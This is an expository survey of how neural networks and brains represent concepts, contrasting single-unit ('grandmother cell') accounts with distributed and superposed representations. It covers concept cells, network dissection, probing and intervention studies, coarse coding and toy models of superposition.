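# Distributed Representations of Concepts in Neural Networks and the Evidence from Representational Similarity Analysis

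## What it means for a network to represent a concept

A distributed representation encodes something as a pattern of activity across many parts of a network, each of which also helps to encode many other things. The idea is an old one in research on artificial neural networks and the brain. It makes concepts hard to locate, because a network can sort photographs of animals well without containing a single component for "dog". Representational similarity analysis compares whole patterns instead. An analyst measures how far apart a network's internal states are for many pairs of inputs, then checks whether a brain, a second network or a hypothesis yields the same arrangement of distances. Researchers disagree about what a match establishes, and much of the disagreement arises because different fields use "represent" and "concept" to mean different things.

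### From an input to a point

An artificial neural network is a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another list, in which each number is the output of one unit, or artificial neuron. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. One common function, the rectified linear unit or "relu", leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the network's errors.

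The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* has an example small enough to work by hand. The task is the rule "if x then y, else z". Each of the three inputs is 0 or 1, and the right answer copies y when x is 1 and copies z when x is 0. Between the inputs and the output sits a hidden layer of two units:

h₁ = relu(x + y − 1)
h₂ = relu(−x + z)

For the input x = 1, y = 1, z = 0, the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs relu(−1), which is 0. The list (1, 0) is the layer's activation vector for that input. If we treat the two numbers as coordinates, the vector represents the input as a point on a plane. This plane is the layer's activation space, with one axis per unit.

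The eight possible inputs land on only three points. The four whose answer is 0 all land on (0, 0). The inputs (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) share the point (1, 0), while (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) share (0, 1). A final unit adds h₁ and h₂ and squashes the result into a number near 0.99 when either is on and near 0.01 otherwise.

Those weights are hand-picked. The chapter also reports the messier weights that the same network learned in one training run. With the learned weights, the input (1, 1, 0) lands near (5.21, 3.79). The input (0, 0, 1), whose answer is 1, lands on the origin, where the hand-built network puts only inputs whose answer is 0. Both versions follow the rule to within about one per cent. So the meaning of a point in activation space depends on where the other inputs land and on what the later layers do with it.

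The same description applies to networks of any size, and only the number of axes changes. The chapter's network for recognising handwritten digits has 512 hidden units, so each image becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space. A large language model computes a much longer vector for each position in a text, and a new one at every layer.

### What counts as a concept

Philosophers have never agreed on what concepts are, so Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, focuses on two roles that concepts play. In the abstractional role, a concept separates the things it applies to from those it doesn't. The Munich metro and the London metro both fall under "metro", and anyone who has the concept can judge new cases fairly well. In the functional role, a concept enables whoever has it to do something. A child has the concept of addition if she can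 solve moderately difficult sums she hasn't seen before. Concepts can fill both roles to different degrees. For example, a child may add positive numbers reliably but fail on negative ones.

Correctly sorting a particular set of examples is weak evidence that a network represents a concept. Freiesleben mentions image classifiers that tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. If every wolf in the test pictures stands in snow, such a classifier will score well without representing the concept "wolf".

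Freiesleben turns the two roles into a test for whether some part of a trained network represents a concept. The part must become active when the network receives instances of the concept, and removing or altering the part must take away or change the concept's job in the network's predictions. A "part" can be one variable or a combination of many, so the definition does not decide in advance between single units and patterns. (Freiesleben does have a view on that, and doubts that single units pass.)

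### The state and what it stands for

Representation involves a vehicle and a content, which are easy to confuse. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, here an activation vector, and the content is what that state represents. In the hand-built network, the vehicle (1, 0) has the content "x and y are both 1", and the pair of numbers need not resemble that fact.

Researchers can know a lot about a vehicle and still disagree about its content. Neuroscientists found decades ago that the frog's optic tectum, a brain region, responds to small dark moving spots and drives the frog's strike at prey. Researchers still debate whether this activity represents "frog food" or "small moving object".

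The choice of test inputs can also mislead. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary experimenter who looks for a brain response to the ripeness of apples, using a variety that turns red as it ripens. A response to redness would look exactly like a response to ripeness. To tell them apart, the experimenter would need apples that can be green when ripe.

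### Information, usable form and use

Scientists use quite different criteria for saying that a state "represents" something. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts these criteria into three levels. At Level 1, a state represents anything it carries information about. At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals, be in a form that a later process could use, or both. At Level 3, the system must actually use the state, so that changing it has effects downstream.

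Information here means statistical dependence, which analysts can measure. Pohl and colleagues define the sensitivity of a state r to a feature s as I(s; r) / H(s), where H(s) is the uncertainty about the feature and I(s; r) is the amount of that uncertainty the state removes, both in bits. If all eight inputs to the small network are equally likely, the hidden layer's sensitivity to the answer is 1, because each of the three points corresponds to only one answer. Its sensitivity to the input z is about 0.34. At (0, 1), z is always 1; at (1, 0), z is equally likely to be 0 or 1; and at (0, 0), z is three times as likely to be 0 as 1. The layer therefore represents z by the Level 1 standard, but does so poorly.

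That standard is so permissive that a person's heart rate counts as representing their excitement. Baker and colleagues point out that it also leaves no room for error. For example, people sometimes see a face in an electrical outlet. If a brain area responded identically to faces and to face-like outlets, its activity would count under Level 1 as an accurate representation of "face or outlet". We can call the response to an outlet a mistake only if we consider what the response is for, such as recognising other people.

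The inputs of the small network show that a state can meet Level 1 without being in a usable form. Together x, y and z determine the answer, so they carry all the information about it. But no weighted sum of them can separate the cases where the answer is 1 from those where it is 0. Suppose some sum ax + by + cz + d were positive exactly when the answer is 1. Adding its values for (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), where the answer is 1, gives a + b + c + 2d, which must be positive. Adding its values for (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), where the answer is 0, gives the same total, which cannot be positive, so no such sum exists. The hidden layer solves the problem by rearranging the inputs so that the plain sum h₁ + h₂ separates the cases. It adds no information about the answer, because no later stage of processing can.

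The retina is the standard biological example. Its signals contain information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain needs several more stages of processing before a simple readout could recover it. Analysts usually take "usable" to mean readable by a weighted sum, on the assumption that the next layer or brain area can compute roughly that. Whether information is usable therefore depends on the reader as well as the state. Baker and colleagues compare this to an encrypted file, which is usable to whoever holds the key.

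A state can be usable but idle, meaning that the network doesn't use it. For example, suppose the small network had a third hidden unit, h₃ = relu(z), with a weight of zero in the final sum. Anyone inspecting the layer could read z perfectly from h₃, but changing h₃ would never alter the output.

Trained networks seem to contain much information that can be read from their activations but that they may not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reported controlled tests in which a probe, a small model trained to predict a property from a network's activations, recovered the property with high accuracy even though the network's task did not require it. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, followed six sizes of the Pythia language models through eight stages of training. A probe could read the target variable almost perfectly from the earliest stage examined, step 1,000. In 43 of the 48 combinations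 of model and stage, however, pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no detectably different effect from pushing them in random directions. A successful readout is therefore poor evidence of use, although the models might still have used the variable in a way that the pushes did not affect.

A network can also make partial use of the information a probe decodes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in the language model Gemma-2-9B and split the model's activations into 16,384 candidate features. Deleting features that weighed heavily in the probe, but to which the model's output was not especially sensitive, reversed 6 per cent of its true-or-false answers, compared with 1 per cent for random features. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the output reversed 13 to 27 per cent, depending on how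 many were deleted.

Evidence for Level 3 comes from interventions, which are deliberate changes to an internal state. In monkeys, electrically stimulating neurons in visual area MT that are tuned to one direction of motion biases the animals' reports towards that direction. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a similar experiment on the company's model Claude. The researchers asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When they replaced the model's internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", its answer changed from 8 to 6. Whether the model uses a representation depends on the task, though. With a Spanish passage as input, replacing the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language, but had no effect when it had to continue the text.

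Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, and someone who wants to reuse a network's activations for a new task may need only Level 2. Still, in their informal poll at a neuroscience conference in 2024, some researchers placed their thinking at a higher level than their publications, and none placed it at a lower one. Baker and colleagues put representational similarity analysis at Level 2 because it compares the form of information in two systems without testing whether either uses it.

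### One unit each, or a pattern for each

The remaining distinction is between local and distributed representations. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart defined both in *Distributed Representations* (1986), and most later writers follow their definitions. A local representation assigns one unit to each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities.

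| Concept | Four units | Two units, code A | Two units, code B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 | 1 1 |
| dog | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 | 0 0 |
| car | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 | 1 0 |
| truck | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 | 0 1 |

The four-unit code is local. An investigator who finds the third unit on can say "car" and be right. Under either two-unit code, a single active unit leaves two candidates open, and only the whole pattern identifies the concept. (Real units take graded values and real layers have hundreds or thousands of them, which leaves far more room for patterns.)

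In the two-unit code A, the first unit is on for cat and dog and off for car and truck, so the code is distributed with respect to "cat" and local with respect to "animal". Whether a representation is local therefore depends on the concept. In the two-unit code B, neither unit marks animals. An animal is present exactly when the two units agree, but no weighted sum of the two can extract this information. The codes also differ in the distances between concepts. Cat is closer to dog than to truck in code A, but closer to both car and truck than to dog in code B. In the local code, every pair of concepts is the same distance apart, so the distances don't reflect that a cat is more like a dog than like a truck.

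The local code can also be misread. The sum of its first two units' outputs detects "animal" perfectly, although nothing in the layer groups cats with dogs. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, makes this point with coloured shapes. If a network has one neuron for red circles, another for red squares and so on, a probe for "red" will succeed. But the grouping comes from the person who trained the probe, and Olah thinks it would be wrong to say that the network has a "red" feature.

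If no single unit is the concept, we need another way to show that the network has it. Freiesleben's test applies to a part of the network, so in a layer of a thousand units somebody has to choose which combination of units to treat as the part. Comparing the distances between activation patterns avoids that choice but doesn't show whether the network uses the way those patterns are arranged. Intervening on a state can show that the network uses it, but what the state represents may still be disputed, as it is for the frog's tectum.

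## The view that single units stand for concepts

If each concept had its own unit, finding a network's concepts would be fairly easy. An investigator could look for whatever activates a unit, then remove the unit and check that the concept is lost. The brain version of such a unit is jokingly called a "grandmother cell". Zimmer (2009) traces the name to a story that the neuroscientist Lettvin told his students. A surgeon removes all of a patient's "mother cells", leaving him able to remember the blintzes he ate every Thursday but unable to say who cooked them, and then moves on to grandmother cells.

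### Neurons that respond to one person

By 2009 there was some striking evidence for something like these cells, although most scientists, by Zimmer's account, thought they were fictional. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) worked with eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. They first showed each patient about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, and noted which ones made a neuron fire. They later showed three to eight different views of the people and things in the pictures that did.

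One neuron fired in response to all seven pictures showing the actress Jennifer Aniston alone and was nearly silent for most of the other 80 pictures. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the written words "Halle Berry", but not to other images of Catwoman. These pictures and the written name have no obvious visual feature in common.

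Such neurons were a minority. The electrodes picked up 993 signals, some from single neurons and some from small clusters. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of the 132 responded to varied views of the same person, place, animal or object. Only eight responded to both a person and the person's written name. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports a higher proportion in more recent recordings, where 86 of 314 neurons that responded to exactly one picture also responded to the matching name.

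Researchers now call these neurons concept cells, and two later experiments strengthen the case for the name. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, showed every stimulus 30 times instead of six, which let them compare a neuron's responses to different pictures of one person. The responses were close to all-or-none. A decoder could tell better than chance which picture the patient was looking at for only 7 of 35 responsive neurons. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, studied 61 concept neurons during a picture comparison task. Thirty-three of them fired at pictures of other things only when the patient had to compare those things with the neuron's own concept. This looks more like a response to thinking of the concept than to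 seeing it.

### Bowers and the piece of toast

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that each neuron stands for one thing. Some of their neurons responded to two people. They also had time to test only a tiny fraction of all pictures, so if half an hour was enough to find one that activated a neuron, other pictures would probably activate it too. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

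The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009) that the field gave up on grandmother cells too soon. His argument relies on the difference between what a neuron responds to and what it codes for. A 1981 model of reading, the interactive activation model, has one unit for each word. The input "blur" strongly activates the unit for "blur" and partly activates the unit for "blue", because the words look alike, but the "blue" unit still codes only for "blue". By the same reasoning, a neuron that responds to both Aniston and Kudrow might code for Aniston alone.

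Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, replied that this changes the subject from activity to knowledge. In the reading model, the knowledge that "time" is a word is stored in the connections of one unit, and the model loses the word if that unit is removed. But recordings of how selectively a neuron fires can't show where knowledge is stored. The recordings don't support one neuron per thing either. One estimate based on them is that a familiar object activates about 2 in every 1,000 medial temporal neurons, or some two million cells, and that each cell responds to 50 to 150 objects. Bowers suggested that those 50 to 150 might all be views of one person. Plaut and McClelland answered that the estimate refers to distinct things. If each neuron responded to only one thing, and that thing made up 0.2 per cent of the total, a person could recognise only 500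 things.

Their main objection is that a localist has to say which things get a unit. Take a particular piece of toast that Bowers may have eaten for breakfast. He had never seen it before, so he can't have had a neuron for it, yet he recognised it as toast. A localist can say that the neuron stands for toast in general, but people can also tell apart different breads, different degrees of browning, and butter from Marmite. Wherever the localist stops adding units, some unit will cover things that people occasionally need to tell apart. The localist could instead assign a unit to every piece of toast ever eaten and have them all contribute when a new piece turns up, but recognition would then depend on many units at once, so the representation would no longer be local.

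Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, objects that the theory only ever concerned familiar items. The 2009 paper had already included the statement that "no one ever claimed there were individual neurons for unfamiliar words". Bowers, Martin and Gale make the same point against later critics in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*. This is a fair answer about one particular slice of toast. But toast in general and buttered toast are both familiar, and restricting the theory to familiar items doesn't determine whether they share a neuron.

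Plaut and McClelland propose instead that networks represent similar things with overlapping patterns of activity, and that experience adjusts how much these patterns overlap. They care less about whether single units are interpretable than about whether a model has the same similarity structure as the brain, which representational similarity analysis measures.

Concept-cell researchers now emphasize groups of neurons. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, treat each concept cell as a member of an assembly that partly overlaps with the assemblies for associated concepts. One cell they describe fired for Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who both acted in *Rocky* films, but not for Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. Arruda and Quian Quiroga attribute this to associations the patient had learned.

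Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, explain the selectivity differently. They showed patients 500 images and used activity in the ventral temporal cortex, a visual area, to arrange the objects in a space of features. Medial temporal neurons responded to objects within particular regions of that space, so a neuron could look like a concept cell because similar things lie close together. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reject a similar account of responses to faces. They say the study behind that account showed each picture only once, used a weak criterion for a response, and found responses too late to be perceptual. Both sides accept that a neuron responds to several things, but they disagree about why. By the definitions of Hinton and colleagues, both are describing a distributed representation, though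 one in which few neurons are active at a time.

### Naming the units of an image network

With an artificial network, an analyst can inspect every unit and try as many images as they like. One technique, activation maximization, works backwards from a unit to an image. The analyst starts with some image x, such as random noise, and calculates how the unit's output a(x) would change if each pixel changed slightly. The analyst then shifts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the output, and repeats the step many times:

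x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

Here η is a small step size. The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes. Analysts usually add constraints that make the image look less like static. A person then looks at the image and says what it shows.

Freiesleben describes Olah and colleagues as perhaps the strongest proponents of the single-unit view. In 2020 they concluded, from many images generated to excite individual units, that units in vision networks store separate, nameable concepts and that the arithmetic between units amounts to logical reasoning with those concepts. Freiesleben is unconvinced. The image depends heavily on the starting point and on the exact quantity that the analyst maximises. For one unit, three runs by Olah and colleagues gave what look like cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. People are also good at seeing familiar things in strange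 pictures. Finally, an image that excites a unit does not show what the rest of the network does with the unit's output.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a score instead of human judgement to interpret units. They tested convolutional units, which apply the same weights at every position in an image and so produce a coarse map of where they are active. To compare with these maps, they assembled images labelled for colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel.

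For each unit, the method finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions across the whole collection. It enlarges the unit's map to the size of the image and marks the region above that level. Then it compares the marked region with the labelled region for each concept, using a score called intersection over union:

IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one region)

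The method adds up both counts over all the relevant images before dividing. The score ranges from 0 for regions that don't overlap to 1 for identical regions. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if its best-matching concept scored above 0.04, and they summarised a layer by counting how many different concepts had a detector.

Units in early layers mostly matched colours and textures, while more units in late layers matched objects and parts. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour. For the interpretable units in the last convolutional layer of one network, human raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 per cent of labels that people had written.

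### Rotating the axes

A list of matches between units and concepts doesn't show that units are special. Concepts may be so plentiful in activation space that any direction would match one. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier claimed that random combinations of units looked as interpretable as the units themselves. Bau and colleagues tested this claim by rotating the axes of the space.

The two-unit code A from the previous section shows what a rotation does. Its first unit marked animals. Replace the two outputs x and y with (x + y)/√2 and (y − x)/√2, which amounts to a turn of 45 degrees:

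| Concept | Original outputs | Rotated outputs |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 |
| dog | 1, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| car | 0, 1 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| truck | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Dog and car now share a value on the first axis, and cat and truck share one on the second, so neither axis alone separates animals from vehicles. But subtracting the second number from the first does, giving 1.41 for both animals and 0 for both vehicles. The distances between the four points are also unchanged, so an analysis based on those distances would give the same result for both codes.

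Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation Q to the activation vectors f(x) of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, which they had trained to recognise places. They then ran network dissection on the new axes. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. Lost information can't explain the drop, because a network that undid Q before the next layer would give exactly the same answers as the original.

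This comparison with random directions is the best evidence that single units are special, and it counters the suggestion that people read concepts into whatever direction they inspect. But a unit can do better than random directions without being the best direction for any concept. *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020) interprets the result in the same limited way and discusses it alongside other work in which single concepts involved several units.

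### Low scores and missing units

Freiesleben thinks the detailed results of network dissection are less impressive. The threshold of 0.04 is very low, and Bau and colleagues don't explain it. Even the best examples they display reach only about 0.30. In ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of units pass the threshold for any concept. Only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, while up to 37 units match "airplane".

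Suppose a unit's marked regions cover 0.5 per cent of the pixels, and so do the labelled lamps. Unrelated regions of that size would score about 0.0025 by chance, so the threshold of 0.04 is sixteen times better than chance. It is still a poor match, because only about 8 per cent of the lamp pixels would fall inside the unit's regions. The method also limits the score for large concepts. If sky covers 5 per cent of the pixels, a unit that marks 0.5 per cent can't score above 0.1, even if it marks only sky. The 80 per cent drop in the rotation test also shows that the threshold is not so low that anything could pass it. The scores support a real association between units and concepts, but "airplane detector" is too strong a name for a unit that passes.

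A good match also doesn't show that the network uses the unit, which Freiesleben's test requires. Freiesleben reports that when Bau's group removed units in 2018, overall accuracy changed little and performance on individual classes fell by about 8 per cent on average, although one class lost 50 per cent. He infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm to ResNet's recognition of airplanes. That inference seems hasty because, as Plaut and McClelland note, most localist theories assume several redundant copies of each unit. Removing a few copies should then do little harm, even if removing all of them would do a lot. The small average losses do count against the simpler view that each concept has one indispensable unit.

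Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks need selective units, meaning units that respond differently to some classes of image than to others. According to Freiesleben's description, they added a term to the training objective that could increase or decrease selectivity. Decreasing it could improve performance, while increasing it made performance worse. A follow-up found that networks with less selectivity were more robust to natural changes in images, though more selectivity could help against some deliberately deceptive inputs. Bau and colleagues had earlier found, similarly, that batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, substantially reduced the number of detectors, yet accuracy was 50.5 per cent with it and 50.0 per cent without.

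These findings show that a network can perform well without selective units, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has.

### Units against better-chosen directions

The networks in these studies are image classifiers from the 2010s, and few people now defend the view that each of their units stands for a concept. In *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (2024), Bau taught students that some neurons seem to encode specific concepts but that many others have no clear meaning. Researchers still try to explain single neurons, mostly by finding what activates them. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) evaluates explanations of that kind and leaves explanations of a neuron's effect on the output to future work.

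Recent studies compare units with directions chosen by an algorithm, which is a harder test than comparing them with random directions. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) used a version of AlexNet trained to classify objects. It compared the network's most important units with its most important principal components, the directions along which the activation vectors vary most. The components accounted for more of what the network does, and people found them easier to interpret.

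Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 481 participants, in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised March 2026). They sampled 80 units from each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each unit, they took the 300 images that activated it most and used an algorithm to break the layer's activations on those images into ten directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated either the unit or the direction, alongside nine that did not, and chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

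In the first experiment, people scored 78.8 per cent with units and 83.5 per cent with directions. However, participants could answer some trials without working out what the unit responded to. If one group was full of monkeys, for example, they could choose the new image without a monkey. The second experiment matched the types of object in the two groups, and the gap widened, with scores of 76.2 per cent for units and 85.1 per cent for directions. For VGG16, the scores were 77.1 and 81.5 per cent. The researchers' inspection of the trials suggested that the matching had only partly worked, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

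Small changes to a direction affected ResNet50's output about as much as changes to the corresponding unit, and affected VGG16's slightly more, so the directions' greater interpretability did not come from being less relevant to the networks' decisions. Units were still fairly interpretable, since people who saw the images that most strongly activated a unit could usually recognise another one. This fits the rotation test, because units are more interpretable than arbitrary directions but less interpretable than well-chosen combinations of units.

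Colin and colleagues also measured how concentrated each direction is, on a scale from 0 for a perfectly even spread over the units to 1 for a single unit. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. For comparison, a direction that drew equally on a third of the units in a 512-unit layer would score 0.44.

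## The view that concepts are patterns across many units

The case for spreading concepts over many units is much older than these image classifiers. In 1986, Hinton and colleagues argued that units that each respond to many things can together be more precise than units that each respond to one. They called this scheme coarse coding.

### Coarse units and exact positions

Suppose a network has to record where a dot lies on a grid of 30 columns and 30 rows. A local code needs 900 units, one per square. Hinton, in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, describes a cheaper scheme with three overlapping arrays of larger cells. Let each cell be three squares wide and three squares high, with one unit per cell, and shift each array by one column and one row from the one before. A dot in column 5, row 8 then turns on three units:

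| Array | Columns covered by the active cell | Rows covered |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Second | 5 to 7 | 8 to 10 |
| Third | 3 to 5 | 6 to 8 |
| In all three | 5 | 8 |

Each unit narrows the dot's position to nine squares, but only one square lies in all three cells. Each array has 100 units, not counting some extra cells at the edges, so 300 units can locate the dot as precisely as 900 units with one for each square.

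The saving grows with the number of properties to encode. Hinton and colleagues imagine a feature moving in a straight line through a space of k dimensions, where each unit responds within a zone of radius r. The set of active units changes whenever the line enters or leaves a zone. The number of zones in the line's path is proportional to the number of units, n, and to the cross-section of a zone, which grows as r^(k−1). The accuracy a therefore follows

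a ∝ n · r^(k−1)

Doubling the radius doesn't change the accuracy in one dimension, but doubles it in two. An edge in three-dimensional space takes six numbers to describe, so doubling the radius multiplies the accuracy by 32.

Coarse coding has trouble when several things are present at once. On the grid above, dots in columns 4 and 6 of a row turn on exactly the same units as dots in columns 4, 5 and 6. As a rule of thumb, Hinton and colleagues suggest making the zones about as wide as the usual gap between things that appear together.

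### What overlap gains and costs

Overlapping patterns also let a network generalise. Suppose the pattern for "chimpanzee" is 1 1 1 0 and the pattern for "gorilla" is 1 1 0 1. To store the fact that chimpanzees like onions, training raises the weight from each active chimpanzee unit to a "likes onions" unit from 0 to 1/3. That unit's input is now 1 for chimpanzees and 2/3 for gorillas, although the network was trained only on the fact about chimpanzees. With one unit per animal, the input for gorillas would have stayed at 0. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, training lowers the weights from the units that all apes share, which narrows the generalisation back towards chimpanzees.

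If only chimpanzees like onions, the gorilla's 2/3 is a mistake. Hinton and colleagues call this harmful effect interference. It is the same effect as useful generalisation, so perpendicular patterns would prevent both.

A calculation by Hinton and colleagues suggests that overlapping patterns can support arbitrary pairings, such as those between spellings and meanings, even though similar patterns tend to have similar effects. Suppose each word activates 10 middle units, each unit serves 40 words, and each element of meaning belongs to 1 per cent of words. A middle unit supports every element found in any of its 40 words, and an element comes on only if all 10 active units support it. The chance that one unit supports a given wrong element is 1 − 0.99³⁹, or about 0.324, so the chance that all 10 do is 0.324¹⁰, or about 13 in a million.

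They also trained a network of this kind, with 20 middle units, to give the meanings of 20 words, and it reached 99.9 per cent accuracy. After they removed one middle unit, it made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, typically spread over several words. If each unit had stood for one word, removing one would have caused about 500 errors, all on the same word. In 83 of the 140 errors, the network produced exactly the meaning of a different word.

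In another test they added noise to the connections, which cut accuracy from 99.3 to 64.3 per cent, and then retrained the network on all but a few of the words. It also improved substantially on the omitted words. Every weight helps encode every word, so repairing the weights for some words partly repairs them for the rest. A network with separate units for separate words would not recover this way.

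### Sharing as the test of distribution

A network that gives each concept five units of its own can survive the loss of one, even though its concepts share no units. According to the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Local versus Distributed Representations*, the philosopher Tim van Gelder called a representation that merely uses many units "extended", and argued in 1991 that a distributed one must also involve superposition. Two contents are superposed if the same units or weights represent both. Van Gelder's dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989), had already made superposition the essence of distributed representation. Hinton's word network superposes concepts in both its units and its weights, unlike the network with five separate units per concept.

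Superposition comes in degrees, and the amount an analyst finds depends on how they count resources. One network can also contain both local and distributed units. The LibreTexts chapter describes an experiment by Medler, Dawson and Kingstone, who trained a network with 16 hidden units on a logic problem and then removed the units one at a time. Removing a unit caused more severe and more specific damage when the unit's function was more local.

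Jerry Fodor, a leading critic of neural networks with distributed representations, asked what those representations are distributed over. He argued that if the answer is neurons, the claim is only about hardware, and if it is smaller representations, the claim repeats the old idea that complex concepts are built from simple ones. Shea, in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, replies that units can carry information without representing anything themselves. One of his examples is a colour network that receives each light reading, from 0 to 255, as eight binary units. The pattern 11010011 stands for 211, but the final 1 by itself shows only that the number is odd. Recovering the reading takes a weighted sum of all eight units, with weights 128, 64, 32 and so on down to 1.

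### A concept as a direction

Most current work on language models starts from weighted sums like this one. On this view a concept is a direction in activation space:

v = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here uᵢ is the axis for unit i, and wᵢ is that unit's weight in the concept. If the units' outputs on some input are a₁ to aₙ, the concept's strength on that input is w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ. A local representation is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

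In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give several reasons to expect networks to store concepts along directions. Networks consist mostly of weighted sums, so a later unit needs only one step to pick out a concept stored this way. In word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

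"Toy Models of Superposition" uses the word "feature" for whatever a direction encodes, but finds the term hard to define. Defining a feature as any function of the input would include mixtures such as cat-plus-car, while defining it as any property that people understand would exclude a chemical pattern that a network had discovered and chemists hadn't. The paper settles on a third definition, a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron, and acknowledges that this is slightly circular. This definition also still depends on single units, because it treats a direction as a substitute for the neuron that a larger network would have had.

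*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a simple way to find a concept's direction from examples. To find the direction for "striped", an analyst collects perhaps only 30 photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activation vectors at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. For the rotated animal code in the previous section, this gives 0.71u₁ − 0.71u₂, along which both animals score 1 and both vehicles score 0.

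Kim and colleagues then test whether the direction matters to an output such as "zebra". For each zebra picture, they calculate whether a tiny push along the direction would raise the zebra score, and they report the fraction of pictures for which it would. Because even a random set of photographs yields a direction, they repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if the fraction differs reliably from 0.5.

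A direction that passes this test still reflects the examples used to find it, and those examples may not match its name. When Kim and colleagues used a "CEO" direction to rank pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because the CEOs in the examples wore suits.

### More directions than units

A layer of n units has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. If the angle between any two directions can be anywhere from about 78 to 102 degrees, which keeps the cosine between -0.2 and 0.2, a standard argument about random directions guarantees room for roughly e^(n/100) of them. That is about 22,000 for a layer of 1,000 units and 485 million for a layer of 2,000.

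The price is again interference, which is easy to calculate for three concepts in two units. Let the units' outputs be positive or negative, and space the directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)
B = (−0.5, 0.87)
C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these directions is −0.5, so the reading for each concept is its own value minus half the sum of the other two values.

| Concepts present | Activation vector | Readings for A, B, C | Readings after relu |
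|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one concept present, the relu removes the interference completely. With two, both readings are half what they should be, and with all three, the layer's activity is the same as when none is present. So the scheme works only if the concepts are sparse, meaning rarely present. If each appears independently in 5 per cent of inputs, two or more appear together in only 0.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if each appears in half of inputs.

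Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the networks kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity they kept four features in two opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent they kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring features in the pentagon have a cosine similarity of 0.31, so some of the interference is positive, and a ReLU alone can't remove that part.

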